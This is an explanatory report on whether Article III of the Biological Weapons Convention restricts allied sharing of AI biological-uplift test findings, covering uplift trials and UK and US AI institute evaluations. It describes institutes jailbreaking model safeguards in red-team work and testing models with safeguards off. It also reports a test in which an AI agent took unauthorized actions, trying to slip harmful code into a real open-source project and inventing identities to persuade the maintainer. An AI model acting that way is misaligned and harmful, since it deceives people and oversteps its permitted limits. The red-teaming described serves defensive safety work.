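# Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention and the Sharing of AI Biological Uplift Findings Among Allies

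## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and what is an AI uplift finding?

The Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention) is a 1972 treaty whose parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological or toxin weapons. In Article III, they also promise not to transfer these weapons or help other states obtain them. Governments now test advanced AI models to measure how much the models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they share the results with allied governments and the companies that built the models. Whether Article III restricts this sharing depends on what the Convention bans and what the results contain.

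### The Convention and its parties

The UN General Assembly approved the convention's text in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, an introductory note by the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov for the UN's legal website. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975.

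The Convention has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor joined. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives 190 parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The UN figure looks more reliable, because a 2025 background document from the BWC Implementation Support Unit lists Comoros as the 188th party, which makes Kiribati the 189th. All five permanent members of the Security Council are parties, including the United Kingdom and the United States, which have the two main government bodies that test advanced AI models.

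The Convention has no inspectorate. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty of the same period relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance, and the later Chemical Weapons Convention has an international organization to implement it. The Biological Weapons Convention has only the Implementation Support Unit, a four-person office in Geneva that supports meetings, helps governments put the treaty into practice and handles their annual reports.

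Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol of binding measures to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A working group open to all parties is now trying again. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of reports from the conference floor by the analyst Richard Guthrie, covers the group's August 2026 session. Delegations had by then settled, formally or informally, 93.5 percent of the wording of a draft report, but were still arguing that week over whether any future verification arrangement could be legally binding. The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, and reports to the 2027 Review Conference. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, and its agreed statements guide how they interpret the articles.

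In the meantime, governments rely on what they tell one another. Each year they are supposed to file reports on their high-security laboratories, their biodefense programs (work to detect, prevent or treat the effects of biological attack), unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. By 12 September 2025 the Implementation Support Unit had received 108 reports for that year, so about 80 parties had not filed. Filing is a political commitment and involves no inspection. A government that shares an AI test result therefore judges for itself, at least at first, whether the Convention allows the sharing.

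### The general purpose criterion

Article I contains the central ban. It covers biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to spread them in war or for any other hostile purpose. Whether a state may hold an agent depends on the type of agent, the amount and the purpose, a test called the general purpose criterion. The article does not list forbidden organisms.

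A vaccine laboratory may lawfully keep a few vials of the bacterium that causes anthrax to check whether a new vaccine works, because both the agent and the small amount fit a protective purpose. If a state grows the same strain in bulk and stores it to fill munitions, Article I forbids the stock, because no vaccine program needs that much. Even a few vials are unlawful if a government keeps them to pick the best strain for an attack, because that use has no peaceful justification.

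This approach made the ban durable. Article I covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so an organism designed with an AI model falls under the ban just as a natural one does. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, concludes that the definition can adapt to current and future technology without being rewritten. It also finds that the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent. An inspector who saw only the vials in the example above could not tell the vaccine laboratory from the weapons program, and the Convention does not provide for inspections.

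The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that the treaty does not ban biodefense programs, and Tuzmukhamedov lists vaccines, antidotes, protective gear and filtration systems among the things a state may develop. Such work often requires a state to handle the agents it wants to defend against and to study how an attacker might use them. Testing whether an AI model could help an attacker is similar, since the tester has to examine the model's help in order to judge it.

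Five other articles matter for the exchange of such tests:

- Article III forbids a state to transfer the banned items to any recipient, or to assist, encourage or induce any state, group of states or international organization to make or acquire them.
- Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory and wherever else it has jurisdiction or control, for instance through criminal penalties and export controls (laws that require permission before sensitive goods or know-how go to foreign recipients).
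- Article V commits the parties to consult one another and to cooperate in solving any problem that arises in applying the treaty.
- Article VI allows a state that suspects a breach to bring a complaint, with its evidence, to the UN Security Council, and commits the parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens.
- Article X commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for the peaceful use of biological agents.

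Articles III and X are in tension, and the parties have disagreed for decades about where one should yield to the other. According to CBW Events, in August 2026 exporting states still wanted the final say over their exports, and importing states still wanted a way to contest refusals. The dispute is mostly about goods and licenses, but it also matters for AI testing, because a government that shares a result with an ally for defensive use can cite Article X as readily as a critic can cite Article III.

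### Uplift and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with a baseline such as internet search alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes it more loosely as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. The baseline is important because much of biology is already in textbooks and on public websites, and a model that only repeats it adds little to what a determined person could find.

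In the standard design, researchers recruit people of a known skill level, randomly split them into two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Assessors grade the work without knowing which group each participant was in. The researchers then divide the success rate of the group with the model by that of the group without it. A ratio of 1 means that the model made no difference, and 2 means that people with the model succeeded twice as often.

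Many evaluations put questions directly to the model, without human participants. Chan and colleagues report that on one such test, which covered laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists working within their own specialties. Such a score is evidence of what a model knows, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could get that knowledge out of the model and apply it in the laboratory.

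*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which examined that question in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and 76 with the internet only. The AI group could use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off. The researchers blocked AI models on the study's laptops and network for the other group.

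The participants received safety training but no instruction in technique. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a virus common in gene therapy as a stand-in for a dangerous pathogen.

The trial's preregistered main measure was completion of the three tasks at the core of the sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

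Some of the secondary results favored the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers monitored. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight hindrance and a more than doubled success rate. The chat records show that the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents in the molecular cloning task, which helps explain the modest gains. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

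Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to reveal a moderate effect in either direction. The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The trial is good evidence that eight weeks with one of those chatbots did not make a beginner a competent virologist. It does not show the most that a beginner, or a trained biologist, could do with a model from late 2026.

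Results vary widely by task. Chan and colleagues discuss the Hong trial alongside a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also cite two earlier exercises on planning, in which OpenAI and the research organization RAND found no statistically significant uplift, and a later argument that researchers overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. They warn against comparing the figures directly, because the studies range from written questions to weeks at the bench. A statement that a model "gives uplift" therefore means little without knowing who the users were, what they attempted and what they were compared against.

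The part of Article III on assistance covers help to states and international organizations. Most published trials, however, recruit novices as a proxy for a lone attacker. Chan and colleagues expect states and groups with similar resources to gain less in relative terms, because they already have specialists and equipment, but add that even a modest improvement could matter more in their case. An uplift ratio measured in undergraduates is therefore weak evidence of how much a government could gain from the same model.

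### From a test to a finding

An uplift finding is any result of a test of biological uplift, from a one-line judgment to the full record of what the model produced. The Hong trial generated several kinds. A reader learns no biology from its headline result, 5.2 percent against 6.6 percent. The step-by-step record shows where people with and without AI got stuck, and the transcripts contain the advice the models gave.

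Because the test used a harmless stand-in virus, these records are not very sensitive, and Hong and colleagues could publish much of them. Records from a test closer to weapons work would be more sensitive, since a list of sticking points would show which obstacles a model removes and which remain, and a transcript could itself serve as a set of instructions. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also run biological evaluations. The detail that makes a finding sensitive is often what makes it useful. A developer can hardly repair a model's safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop it from giving dangerous help) without knowing which requests got through, and an allied health or defense ministry can plan little if it hears only that a model is "concerning".

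A detailed finding about how much an AI model helps with weapons work can help its recipient prepare for an attack, but it could also save a weapons program some trial and error. If a government shares such a finding with an ally, is it protecting the ally or passing on weapons knowledge?

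## What do the AI institutes test for, and what do they pass on?

Whether a shared finding protects an ally or passes on weapons knowledge depends largely on how much detail it contains and who receives it. The public record on both is incomplete. The UK and US AI institutes have published some of their joint results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they gave the institutes to test and the feedback they received. Much less is public about what the two governments tell each other.

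### The 2024 agreement and the first joint tests

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, and on 1 April 2024 they agreed a memorandum of understanding. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes it. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", within the limits of national law and their contracts. Nothing in the summary obliges either side to hand over a particular result.

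The institutes get unreleased models from the companies that build them, and a company can attach conditions in its contract. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that set the framework for its access, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses the institute. The US institute also planned to work with its UK partner on safety feedback to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

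Before Anthropic released the first version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model in June 2024, the UK institute had already tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. Public accounts do not make clear whether those results covered biology.

That autumn, the institutes ran their first joint pre-deployment evaluation, testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They published the results on 19 November. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran its own tests of the model's biology, cyber, and software and AI development abilities, and of its safeguards. Both gave their findings to Anthropic before the release. In December 2024 they published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, which did not include safeguard tests.

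### What the biology tests measured

The technical report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), gives biology results only from the US institute. Its testers used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. They chose five of its eight categories, 1,166 questions in all, covering DNA and protein sequences, molecular cloning (cutting, joining and copying pieces of DNA), laboratory protocols, and the figures and tables in research papers. The testers thought the questions on sequences, cloning and protocols might be the most relevant to biological risk, because work with a dangerous agent draws on the same skills.

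The testers made the model answer every question and compared its accuracy with that of PhD-level scientists who had taken the same test. The scientists could skip questions, so the testers gave each skipped question the score that a random guess would earn on average. The scientists could also use software on the sequence and cloning questions, and the testers let the model run programs with standard biology packages on those questions.

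Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly worse than the scientists on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables and slightly better on sequences. Without the software, it did much worse than they did on sequences. In the second evaluation, o1 appeared weaker than the scientists in every category except tables, but it matched them on cloning when the testers asked it each question 20 times and took its most common answer.

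For o1, the testers also rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice sequence questions as open-ended ones. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had earlier got some questions right by ruling out wrong options. Many of o1's errors on the rewritten questions were tiny, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

Neither evaluation compared people working with the model to people working without it, so neither measured uplift directly. The US testers also covered only ordinary research tasks, not the models' knowledge of biological weapons. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) left it uncertain how the model's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. A weapons program would learn almost nothing from these results, which show how two long-outdated models did on an exam that anyone can download.

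The UK institute ran its own biology tests on both models and published none of the findings. Both reports use the same sentence, that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", without giving a reason. The UK tests may have come closer to weapons work, or the institute may have had less confidence in its methods. Either way, the public cannot see the part of the joint testing that matters most for Article III.

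### From scores to safeguards

In February 2025 the UK institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". Fortune (2025) quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, complaining that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. Biology stayed on the agenda through these changes. The UK institute's list of its work in early 2025 included cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities, and safeguards.

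The institutes had begun testing safeguards with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both used jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The US testers used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The UK testers added some they had developed privately and also found they could routinely get past the safeguards.

A more detailed account appears in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). From May 2025 the UK institute tried to break the biological safeguards of two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, as an attacker would. OpenAI gave the testers several things that no outside attacker would have:

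- prototypes of its safeguard systems
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests
- the option to have some protections switched off during a test

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many dangerous requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. When they found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testers tried again. The UK institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to its policy enforcement and further training of its filters. By the end, according to the UK institute, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so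 many warnings that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and outsiders have no published data to check it against.

Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both governments. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both teams access to its systems at various stages of development. The trade publication CyberScoop reported that this access included the classifier system Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests.

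### How joint testing stands in late 2026

The latest public joint evaluation is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only cyber skills. Kimi K3 is a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. No joint evaluation since o1's appears to have included published biology results.

Over the same months, the UK institute's access to American models became less certain. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which cut off foreign users. Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without offering it to the UK institute for testing, although US organizations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation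 of an Anthropic model. The UK Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier.

Later in September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get either company's next models. According to press reports, the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

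In early December the UK institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks, according to the Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute therefore still gets at least some leading American models without these safeguards. It has no legal power to demand them, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and relies on the companies' goodwill.

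The US institute has changed more. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials described a recent request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office. The center has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress its findings to suit the industry, while others expect that closeness to the president could bring more money and influence. The lack of published research is the bigger problem for a study of what allies share, because the US biology scores of 2024 were the only ones that either government published from the joint tests.

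Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, many of them set up with UK help. In 2024, governments agreed to link such bodies in what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation, but the public notice of the meeting does not show members sharing results on particular models.

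The UK has gone further in agreements with single countries. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (13 October 2026) commits the two countries to share information on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced models and to explore coordinated evaluations. A month later, the UK and Norway agreed to explore exchanging knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* also has a separate item on jointly developing AI for defense, and different organizations are in charge of the two items. Two allies can thus cover both testing for dangerous capabilities and building military ones in a single document, and outsiders have to trust that the two kinds of work are kept separate.

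### Why the institutes share

The institutes need common methods because a score means little unless you know how the testers got it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the scientists on sequence questions when it could run software and trailed them when it could not, so an ally who received only one of those results would misjudge the model. In September 2025, NIST (2025) described the joint work as a search for best practices in measuring and setting standards for AI models. The need for common methods pushes the institutes to share more detail, because a partner can't reproduce a score without the questions, tools and instructions behind it.

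The institutes can also check each other's results. In the cyber part of the Claude evaluation, the upgraded model solved 32.5 percent of the US institute's challenges, slightly less than the best rival's 35 percent. It led on the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks, 36 percent to 29, so the two tests ranked the models differently. Published summaries can also contain mistakes. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1's score on the same UK tasks as 36 percent, while the technical report gives 46. A partner with the underlying data could check which is right.

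The developers gain the chance to repair a model before the public can use it. UK AISI says its safeguards work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. In 2025, the US institute found a way to take over computer sessions run by ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Ticong (2026) notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still find problems, but only after the safeguards have gone into use.

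These reasons do not all call for the same level of detail. A developer needs the exact method that defeated its filter, and already has the model that the method unlocks. An ally can align its testing methods with those of the UK and US institutes using harmless questions such as those in LAB-Bench. To plan its defenses, the ally needs to know which tasks a model makes easier and by how much. None of this obviously requires one government to send another a full record of dangerous answers.

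### Who receives the findings

The US and UK institutes each see at least part of the other's work before publication. In both 2024 evaluations they ran separate tests but worked together on the methods and on interpreting the findings, which they could hardly have done without exchanging results. The reports do not show whether the US institute saw the UK's unpublished biology findings.

Developers receive the most detailed findings on record. Anthropic and OpenAI received the initial results of the 2024 tests before releasing their models, and OpenAI's account of 2025 describes regular reports of specific weaknesses. The companies decide how much of this to pass on to their customers. OpenAI, for example, left the two institutes' evaluations out of its safety report on o1.

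US security agencies take part in the testing. For the o1 evaluation, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, while experts from the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests. The cyber experts read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The published reports on the joint tests name no UK agencies in a similar role. Much of what such agencies do is classified, so the absence of UK agencies from these reports is weak evidence that findings stop at the institutes.

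The public receives the least information. Besides the joint reports, the main published source is UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes trends across leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK government described it as a record of what AI systems can do in controlled tests and cautioned that it does not assess real-world risk.

### Five levels of detail

The table sorts findings into five levels, from least to most detailed. The last level, access to a model with its safeguards off, is more a means of producing findings than a finding. The table includes it because a recipient with such access can generate the findings in the other four levels.

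| Level of detail | What the recipient gets | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | A conclusion in a sentence or two, such as "weaker than experts on most tasks" | Both institutes gave such judgments to developers and the public, though the UK institute published none on biology from the joint tests |
| Scores and statistics | Success rates and comparisons with people or other models | The US institute published its biology scores, and the UK institute withheld its own |
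| Test questions and prompting methods | The questions, tools and instructions, and any technique that gets past a refusal | The US institute named its question set, which was already public, and the UK institute reported jailbreaks to OpenAI |
| Model outputs | Full answers and transcripts of the model's work | Experts from US security agencies read cyber transcripts, but no published document shows one government sending biological transcripts to another |
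| Access with safeguards off | The model itself, with its refusals and filters removed or reduced | OpenAI gave the UK institute such models for biological testing |

A finding's subject can matter as much as its level of detail. The complete LAB-Bench question set is harmless, but a one-line judgment that a particular model reliably solves the hardest step in making a weapon could lead a hostile government to that model, even though the judgment contains no biology.

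Scores and methods are also hard to separate in practice. An institute that reports a jailbreak has to describe the inputs that worked, and the developer will usually want to see what the model produced. OpenAI described the UK institute's vulnerability reports as detailed but did not publish them, so they may have contained dangerous model outputs as well as the methods used to elicit them.

Testing a model with its safeguards off carries a further risk, because a model that can act on a computer may do harm during the test. Ticong describes a 2026 UK cyber evaluation in which the testers had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. They recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade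 the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

In the documented cases, companies gave governments unguarded access to their models. OpenAI, an American company, gave its helpful-only models to a British government body. No published document shows the UK or US institute passing such a model to the other. The 2024 agreement is broad enough to cover the UK institute's unpublished biological results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but neither government has disclosed whether the US received them or in how much detail.

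## What does Article III forbid, and does it cover knowledge?

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention mostly refers to physical things, and an uplift finding is information. If the UK institute did send its unpublished biology results to its American partner, it did not transfer a germ, toxin or weapon by doing so. The article could still apply, because it also forbids certain kinds of help. The scope of that ban depends on one long sentence, which negotiators rewrote several times between 1969 and 1971.

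### Two promises in one sentence

Article III contains two promises. In the transfer clause, each party undertakes not to transfer the items that Article I bans "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". In the assistance clause, it promises not to help, encourage or induce others "in any way" to make or obtain the same items. The assistance clause applies only when those others are states, groups of states or international organizations.

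The transfer clause covers every recipient but only certain items. "Any recipient whatsoever" includes a hostile government, an allied government, a company, a terrorist group and a lone scientist. "Directly or indirectly" bars a state from using a middleman, such as a trading firm that will pass the goods on. The banned items are the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery that Article I describes. Agents and toxins count if their type or quantity has no peaceful justification. Equipment counts if it is designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. A sprayer built to spread anthrax over a city qualifies, but an ordinary fermenter, which a vaccine factory or a weapons plant might buy, does not.

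The assistance clause covers any kind of help, but only to certain recipients. Its words "in any way" cover money, training, design advice and the sale of an ordinary fermenter to a weapons program. A state can also break this promise without supplying anything, because it may not encourage or induce another state to seek biological weapons. But the clause names only states, groups of states (a military alliance, for example) and international organizations as recipients, leaving out companies, armed groups and individuals. The clause also does not specify what a helper must know or intend, which matters most when the recipient is an ally.

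The effect of the two clauses therefore depends on what a state passes on and to whom:

| What the state passes on | To a government or international organization | To a company, private group or individual |
|---|---|---|
| A banned agent, toxin, weapon, piece of equipment or means of delivery | Both clauses forbid it | The transfer clause forbids it |
| Know-how that helps the recipient make or obtain one | The assistance clause forbids it | Neither clause clearly forbids it |

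A state that taught a private group to make a toxin weapon, but gave it no toxin, would break Article III only if "transfer" includes passing on knowledge or if another state was backing the group. Such teaching is hardly lawful today, because Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) forbids all states to give any support to private groups that seek biological weapons. But that resolution is a separate source of law, adopted more than 30 years after the parties to the Convention wrote Article III.

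The assistance clause also covers fewer activities than Article I. Article I bars a state from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining the banned items. Article III bars it from helping others "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but omits "develop". A government that helped another with early design work could therefore argue that nobody had yet manufactured anything. That argument is weak if the two governments intended the work to lead to a weapon, since design is a normal step toward manufacture, but much stronger if neither did.

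Finally, Article III binds states, so an AI developer's government can breach it but the developer can't. Article IV requires governments to prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of banned items on their territory, but it doesn't mention transferring those items or helping others obtain them. A government that must prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from acquiring a weapon will in practice have to stop some private transfers. Even so, the treaty contains no express duty to police private exchanges of know-how with foreign recipients.

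### How negotiators arrived at the wording

The text took shape in a disarmament committee in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. SIPRI's *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971), a history by Jozef Goldblat with a postscript on the events of 1971, reprints the main drafts. They differ on three points that affect Article III:

| Draft | Transfer | Assistance | Research |
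|---|---|---|---|
| British, July 1969, revised to August 1970 | No separate ban | Parties may not assist in or permit banned production or acquisition, whoever is responsible | Parties may not conduct, assist or permit research aimed at banned production |
| Soviet bloc, September 1969, revised October 1970 | No ban | Parties may not help states, groups of states or international organizations to develop, produce, acquire or stockpile the weapons | No ban |
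| Soviet bloc, March 1971, revised April 1971 | No ban | Parties may not help the same recipients to act against the Convention | No ban |
| Identical US and Soviet-bloc texts, August 1971 | Parties may not transfer banned items to any recipient | Parties may not help the same recipients to manufacture or acquire banned items | No ban |

Britain wanted a quick agreement on biological weapons alone. It argued that people found them particularly abhorrent, that nobody had used them, and that a ban would be easier to verify than one on chemical weapons. It also warned that science was moving fast and that delay was dangerous. The British draft did not list whom a party was forbidden to help, so a state that helped a company or an armed group make a biological weapon would have been in breach, just as if it had helped a government.

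The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty on chemical and biological weapons. They feared that splitting the two would weaken the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of both in war. Article III's list of states, groups of states and international organizations comes from their draft, as do the verbs "assist, encourage or induce". Arms control was then mostly a matter between governments, which may be why the list includes no one else.

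In March 1971 they reversed course and accepted a treaty on biological weapons only, citing the reluctance of the United States and other Western powers to renounce chemical weapons and a wish to break the deadlock. Their new draft simplified the assistance clause. Parties would not help other states "to take action contrary to the provisions of this Convention", which covered development and stockpiling as well as manufacture. But the draft had no transfer clause, so the assistance clause would not have stopped a government from giving a culture of a dangerous bacterium to a private group.

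The transfer clause appeared on 5 August 1971, when the Soviet bloc and the United States submitted identical texts. According to SIPRI, the new version took account of American criticisms of the spring draft, including that the treaty should use consistent language for weapons and agents. In the August text, Articles II, III and IV use the same list of agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery. The American request is probably why Article III lists physical items where the spring draft had "action contrary to the provisions". If so, the negotiators narrowed the assistance clause largely to make the wording consistent, and they may not have omitted development as a deliberate choice to allow help with it.

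It is harder to establish why the transfer clause was added. In its October report to the UN General Assembly, the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1971) gave Article III one sentence, describing it as "designed to prevent the spread of biological and toxin weapons". It did not explain the separate ban on transfers. Sweden had already argued in the spring of 1970 that a treaty would have to ban transfers of biological warfare agents between countries.

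The most likely model for Article III is the 1968 nuclear non-proliferation treaty. In its first article, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to "assist, encourage, or induce" states without such weapons to make them. Article III has the same structure and nearly the same words. This similarity supports the view that the drafters meant the transfer clause to cover weapons and their ingredients, and the assistance clause to cover everything else that might help a government build them.

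On 17 August, eleven non-aligned countries, among them India, Mexico and Sweden, proposed amendments to the preamble and to the articles on consultation, chemical weapons and peaceful cooperation, but not to Article III. Article III had changed only slightly in the final version, which twelve states submitted on 28 September. The phrase "any agent, toxin, weapon" had become "any of the agents, toxins, weapons", with no evident change of meaning.

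### The missing ban on research

Britain's proposed ban on research would have prohibited parties from conducting, assisting or permitting research aimed at producing banned agents. A government that passed laboratory findings to another country's weapons scientists would have been in breach even if the scientists never produced anything. The Soviet bloc left research out of all its drafts, and the joint text did not restore it. SIPRI records that Britain regretted the omission.

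Helping another state's research may not in itself breach Article III. Sweden's 1970 analysis offers some support for this reading. It concluded that a treaty would have to exempt research from both prohibition and compulsory verification, but could ban the development of warfare agents outright. It counted "preparation of instructions and manuals, as well as training" as part of development.

That distinction is useful for AI findings, although Sweden spoke only for itself and the final treaty does not adopt its scheme. A table of scores on laboratory questions resembles a research result, while a transcript in which a model with its safeguards off explains how to overcome a particular obstacle is closer to a manual. On the Swedish view, a test could therefore start as research and produce a record that belongs with weapons development if it amounts to working instructions.

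The omission of the British draft's ban on research proves less than it may seem to. The ban applied only to research aimed at banned production, so it would have left defensive research alone. A government testing a model to strengthen its safeguards would have had a good defense under that draft too, so dropping the ban is not what made such testing lawful.

The omission also does not protect a state that knowingly supplies research to a weapons program. If the recipient uses the research to manufacture an agent, the donor has helped with manufacture, and the words "in any way" make it hard to argue that research doesn't count as help. The ban's removal matters mainly when a state supports research with an obvious military use but nobody has yet decided to produce anything.

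Drafting history also has limited legal weight. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules for reading treaties, it is a supplementary aid. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning, or to settle the meaning when the text alone is obscure or leads to an absurd result. The difference between the British and final drafts can help an interpreter who is already unsure what "assist" covers, but it can't override the plain words.

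### What the Review Conferences have added

The parties first reviewed the Convention in 1980, and at each later conference they have tried to agree on a final declaration that goes through it article by article. Three statements on Article III recur in these declarations, and the 1996 declaration contains all three. Graham Pearson reprints it in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*, a paper for the delegates who met in 2001.

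The parties affirmed in 1996 that the article is "sufficiently comprehensive to cover any recipient whatsoever" at international, national or subnational level. This adds little to the transfer clause, which already contained the words "any recipient whatsoever". If the statement also applied to the assistance clause, that clause would cover help to a terrorist group. But "recipient" comes from the transfer clause, and elsewhere the same declaration keeps the original terms of the assistance clause, which refer to states, groups of states and international organizations. The statement is therefore most naturally read as confirming the reach of the transfer clause without extending the assistance clause.

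They also agreed that governments should authorize transfers "relevant to the Convention" only when the Convention does not prohibit the intended use. This statement does extend the article. A biological weapon has no lawful use, so no government could authorize its transfer. The statement must therefore concern goods that have both peaceful and hostile uses, such as cultures and laboratory equipment. It depends on the exporting government checking the recipient's purpose.

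Under the third statement, by contrast, states should not use Article III to restrict transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials" for purposes consistent with the Convention. The 1996 declaration "reiterates" this, so the parties had agreed on it before. The statement reflects the long dispute between importing and exporting countries over Article X, the Convention's promise of peaceful exchange.

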